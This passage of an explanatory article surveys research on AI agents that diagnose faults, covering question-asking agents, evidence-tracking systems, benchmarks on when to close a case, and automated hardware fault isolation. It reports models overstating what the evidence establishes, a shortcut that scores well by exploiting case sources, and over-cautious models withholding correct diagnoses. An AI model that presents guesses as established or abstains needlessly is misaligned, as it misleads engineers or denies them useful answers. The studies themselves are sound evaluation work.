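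After each informative answer, the agent multiplies the weights and rescales them, much as in the odds example. One answer can change the odds between two causes by at most a factor of two, so the two checks on the network would have moved the odds only from 7:3 to 7:12.

The researchers tested the agent on 100 solved problems from mechanical, electrical and hydraulic forums. Another model played the user, answering from the forum thread without seeing the solution. An automatic judge scored the diagnoses from 0 to 100. The table also shows the score of the best cause each method considered, whether or not the method chose it.

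| Method | Questions asked | Causes considered | Best cause considered | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 4.3 | 81.2 | 67.3 |
| Up to five questions, then an answer | 5.0 | 4.5 | 83.3 | 72.3 |
| Tree of Thoughts (explores many lines of reasoning) | 2.5 | 21.0 | 84.0 | 61.5 |
| Investigating agent | 5.2 | 9.0 | 89.2 | 79.2 |

Tree of Thoughts produced the most possible causes but performed worst at choosing the final one, so listing many causes is not enough for a good diagnosis. The agent scored modestly higher than simply asking five questions, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

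Removing the search for contrary evidence lowered the agent's final score from 79.2 to 74.0, while removing the weight updates lowered it only to 78.5.

The agent also worked on ten problems twice, once with a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion, its average score fell from 80 to 76, and it chose the suggested cause in two of the ten problems. The drop is small, but a test with ten cases and no other method for comparison is too limited to establish that the agent resists misleading suggestions better than an ordinary chatbot.

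### Scoring the investigation as well as the answer

A diagnosis can be right for poor reasons, so some researchers score the investigation separately from the diagnosis. In *JustDiag!*, Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a system of agents on 66 real incidents from a very large data centre. The system breaks each possible cause into checkable claims, and expert agents judge whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. The system ranks the causes by support minus contradiction, and it can end by declaring the case resolved, provisionally resolved or stalled.

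GPT-5.4 scored the final diagnosis against an engineer's account of the incident and separately scored how well the investigation handled evidence, alternatives and uncertainty. The table compares the system with a version that lacks this record of claims and evidence.

| | JustDiag | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis score | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| Process score | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Incidents completed | 62 of 66 | 65 of 66 |
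| Time per incident | 457 seconds | 316 seconds |
| Tokens per incident | 218,000 | 154,000 |

In a smaller test on ten incidents, the researchers removed the links between findings and evidence. The process score fell from 53.8 to 35.4, but the diagnosis score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1, so someone who read only the final diagnosis might hardly have noticed. Removing the competition between causes slightly raised the diagnosis score, to 55.8. Ten incidents are too few to show whether comparing rival causes improves the diagnosis, but this result does not suggest that it does.

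One incident began with a flood of connections and also showed symptoms of overloaded storage. The simpler version of JustDiag marked the case as resolved and gave the disks as the cause. The full version's leading explanation was that the flood had overwhelmed the application, but it could not rule out two alternatives. It marked the case as stalled and named a check that would distinguish this explanation from the closest alternative. An engineer can run that check, whereas a confident diagnosis of disk trouble could lead them to replace hardware.

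### Teaching a model when to close a case

Official accident investigators often conclude that they cannot determine the cause. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) uses such findings to test whether models stop investigating at the right time. Its 731 cases come from reports on transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects, and from server incidents. A model reads an opening record, requests more evidence from an index, and then declares the case closed or not closed.

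In one case, a small aircraft failed to climb on two takeoffs and hit trees on the third. A later test found a weak cylinder in the engine, but nobody supervised the test and the maintenance records were missing. The official finding was a loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, diagnosed the cylinder as the cause. After fine-tuning on example investigations written by GPT-6 Sol, it left the cause undetermined and cited the missing records.

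The table gives results on 64 test cases. "Overstates" means that the model presents as established what the evidence only suggests.

| Model | Closes cases with a known cause | Leaves undetermined cases open | Overstates | Right cause, not overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.2% | 18.7% | 97% | 3% |
| After fine-tuning | 44.9% | 93.5% | 35% | 43% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 85.4% | 38% | 36% |
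| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 58.5% | 91% | 9% |

Gemini named the right cause in 84% of cases, compared with about 55% for the small model both before and after fine-tuning. But Gemini often overstated how much the evidence established, doing so in 55% of its answers as judged by Claude Sonnet 5 and 91% as judged by GPT-6 Sol.

A model can also score well at closing cases by relying on where each case came from. Most of the aviation and vehicle cases end undetermined, while most cases from the other accident boards have a known cause. A rule that uses only the source averages 83.0% accuracy over the two kinds of case, almost the same as the best trained model (83.3%).

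The researchers therefore removed the evidence behind the conclusion in 23 cases and, for comparison, removed the same amount of other evidence. The fine-tuned model closed 52% of the comparison cases and 26% of the cases missing the key evidence. Gemini closed 100% and 93%, respectively. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the decision to close or not, made the fine-tuned model more accurate but less sensitive to the evidence. It then closed 77% of the comparison cases and 61% of the cases missing the key evidence.

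### Acting on a diagnosis in order to test it

An easy, reversible action can serve as the test of a diagnosis. *SIGMA* (2025) describes Microsoft's system for training models on new and unreliable hardware, where one faulty machine can stop a job that uses 2,048 processors. When a problem matches none of the system's rules, a group of agents looks for the machine responsible. One agent proposes a cause. Another writes code that compares each machine with its own past and with its peers, since healthy machines in the same job behave alike. A third either accepts the diagnosis or has the first agent try again.

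The system still treats the accepted diagnosis as unverified. It isolates the suspected machine and checks whether the job recovers. If the job does not recover, the diagnosis was wrong, and one machine has sat idle unnecessarily for a while.

Recovery is only partial evidence that the isolated machine was at fault, because the system also restarts the job on other machines, and a restart alone can clear some faults. Testing the isolated machine separately would help to show whether it was faulty.

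Average recovery time on the platform fell from 2.5 hours in March 2025 to about ten minutes in July. This drop reflects the whole platform, including its fixed rules and automatic restarts, so it does not measure how often the agents were right.

The same method does not suit faults in the training recipe, where a test may take days. *SIGMA* lists two such failures, which took 11 and 14 days to diagnose. The first had wasted less than half a day of training, and the second 15 days.

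### What caution costs

Ten technically trained people tried the investigating agent on their own problems. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the agent 3.0 for saving time and the direct answer 4.8, but they preferred the agent overall (4.5 against 3.0). JustDiag took 45% longer than its simpler version and used 42% more tokens.

A model can also withhold a correct diagnosis, which is a less visible error. The fine-tuned model in Bi, Wang and Ma's study left open more than half of the cases it should have closed. It named the specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open, and a bare "not closed" gives an engineer little useful information. When the researchers also rewarded well-judged conclusions during reinforcement learning, one version closed only 17% of the cases it should have.

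The value of abstaining depends on what a wrong diagnosis would trigger. *The Abstention Protocol* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in data-centre networks and can trigger repairs automatically. When the system abstains, it blocks the automatic repair and sends engineers a summary of the partial evidence. According to internal reviews, this cut wrongly triggered repairs by more than 80%. Missing monitoring data caused about 60% of the abstentions, so better monitoring would reduce them.

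When a short script crashes, trying the most likely fix and rerunning the program takes a minute, so it makes little sense for a chatbot to ask five questions first.

Models may also come to need less computing power to find good tests. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how much computing power models need for their experiments to match the best human expert on open-ended AI research tasks. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

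### When the method fails

The odds compare only the causes on the list. Suppose the person with the poor network had reserved 10% probability for an unlisted cause, such as a bug that reshuffles the labels on every pass through the data, and split the other 90% between overfitting and underfitting as before. No network can fit labels that keep changing, so this bug would very probably produce both test results (say, 95% and 90% likely). The two results would raise the unlisted cause from 10% to 46%, with underfitting at 52% and overfitting at 2%. Someone who had left it out would be 97% sure of underfitting and might train a larger network. Comparing the data and code with a trusted reference is more likely to find such a fault.

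Models often fail to notice that the right answer is missing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) removed the correct option from nearly 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions, and five leading models still chose one of the remaining options in 53–82% of cases. Prompts that stressed safety reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The investigating agent can add causes to its list as answers arrive. Without this ability, the score of the best cause it considered fell from 89.2 to 79.3.

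Changing one thing at a time fails when several faults mask each other. In *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo et al., 2026), an agent planted two or three bugs in each of 42 trained networks, so that undoing any single bug recovered less than 20% of the lost performance. Other agents then had to repair the networks by editing their internal values. Most agents found the bugs, but they often undid a correct edit because the score had not yet improved.

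The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, while most models recovered 10–38%. The strongest runs kept such edits and compared the network's behaviour on the same inputs before and after each edit. More time also helped. On nine of the problems, Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours.

The researchers designed these bugs to hide each other, so real faults will usually be easier to separate. But faults also hid each other in the wine script from the sycophancy experiment, where weakening the penalty showed no clear benefit until the student also scaled the columns. Testing two suspected faults properly takes four runs: one with neither fix, one with each fix alone, and one with both. Each additional suspected fault doubles the number of runs, which is practical for a script that takes seconds but not for a large model.

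Sometimes no test on the existing evidence can confirm a diagnosis. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) contains records of failed agent runs that fit several causes equally well. Naming one cause is unsupported even when it happens to be right, so the benchmark counts unsafe answers on these records separately from needless abstentions on records that do have an answer. Faults that depend on timing pose a similar problem because an engineer may be unable to reproduce them. In such cases, the only option is to collect new evidence, such as a log that the program did not write the first time.
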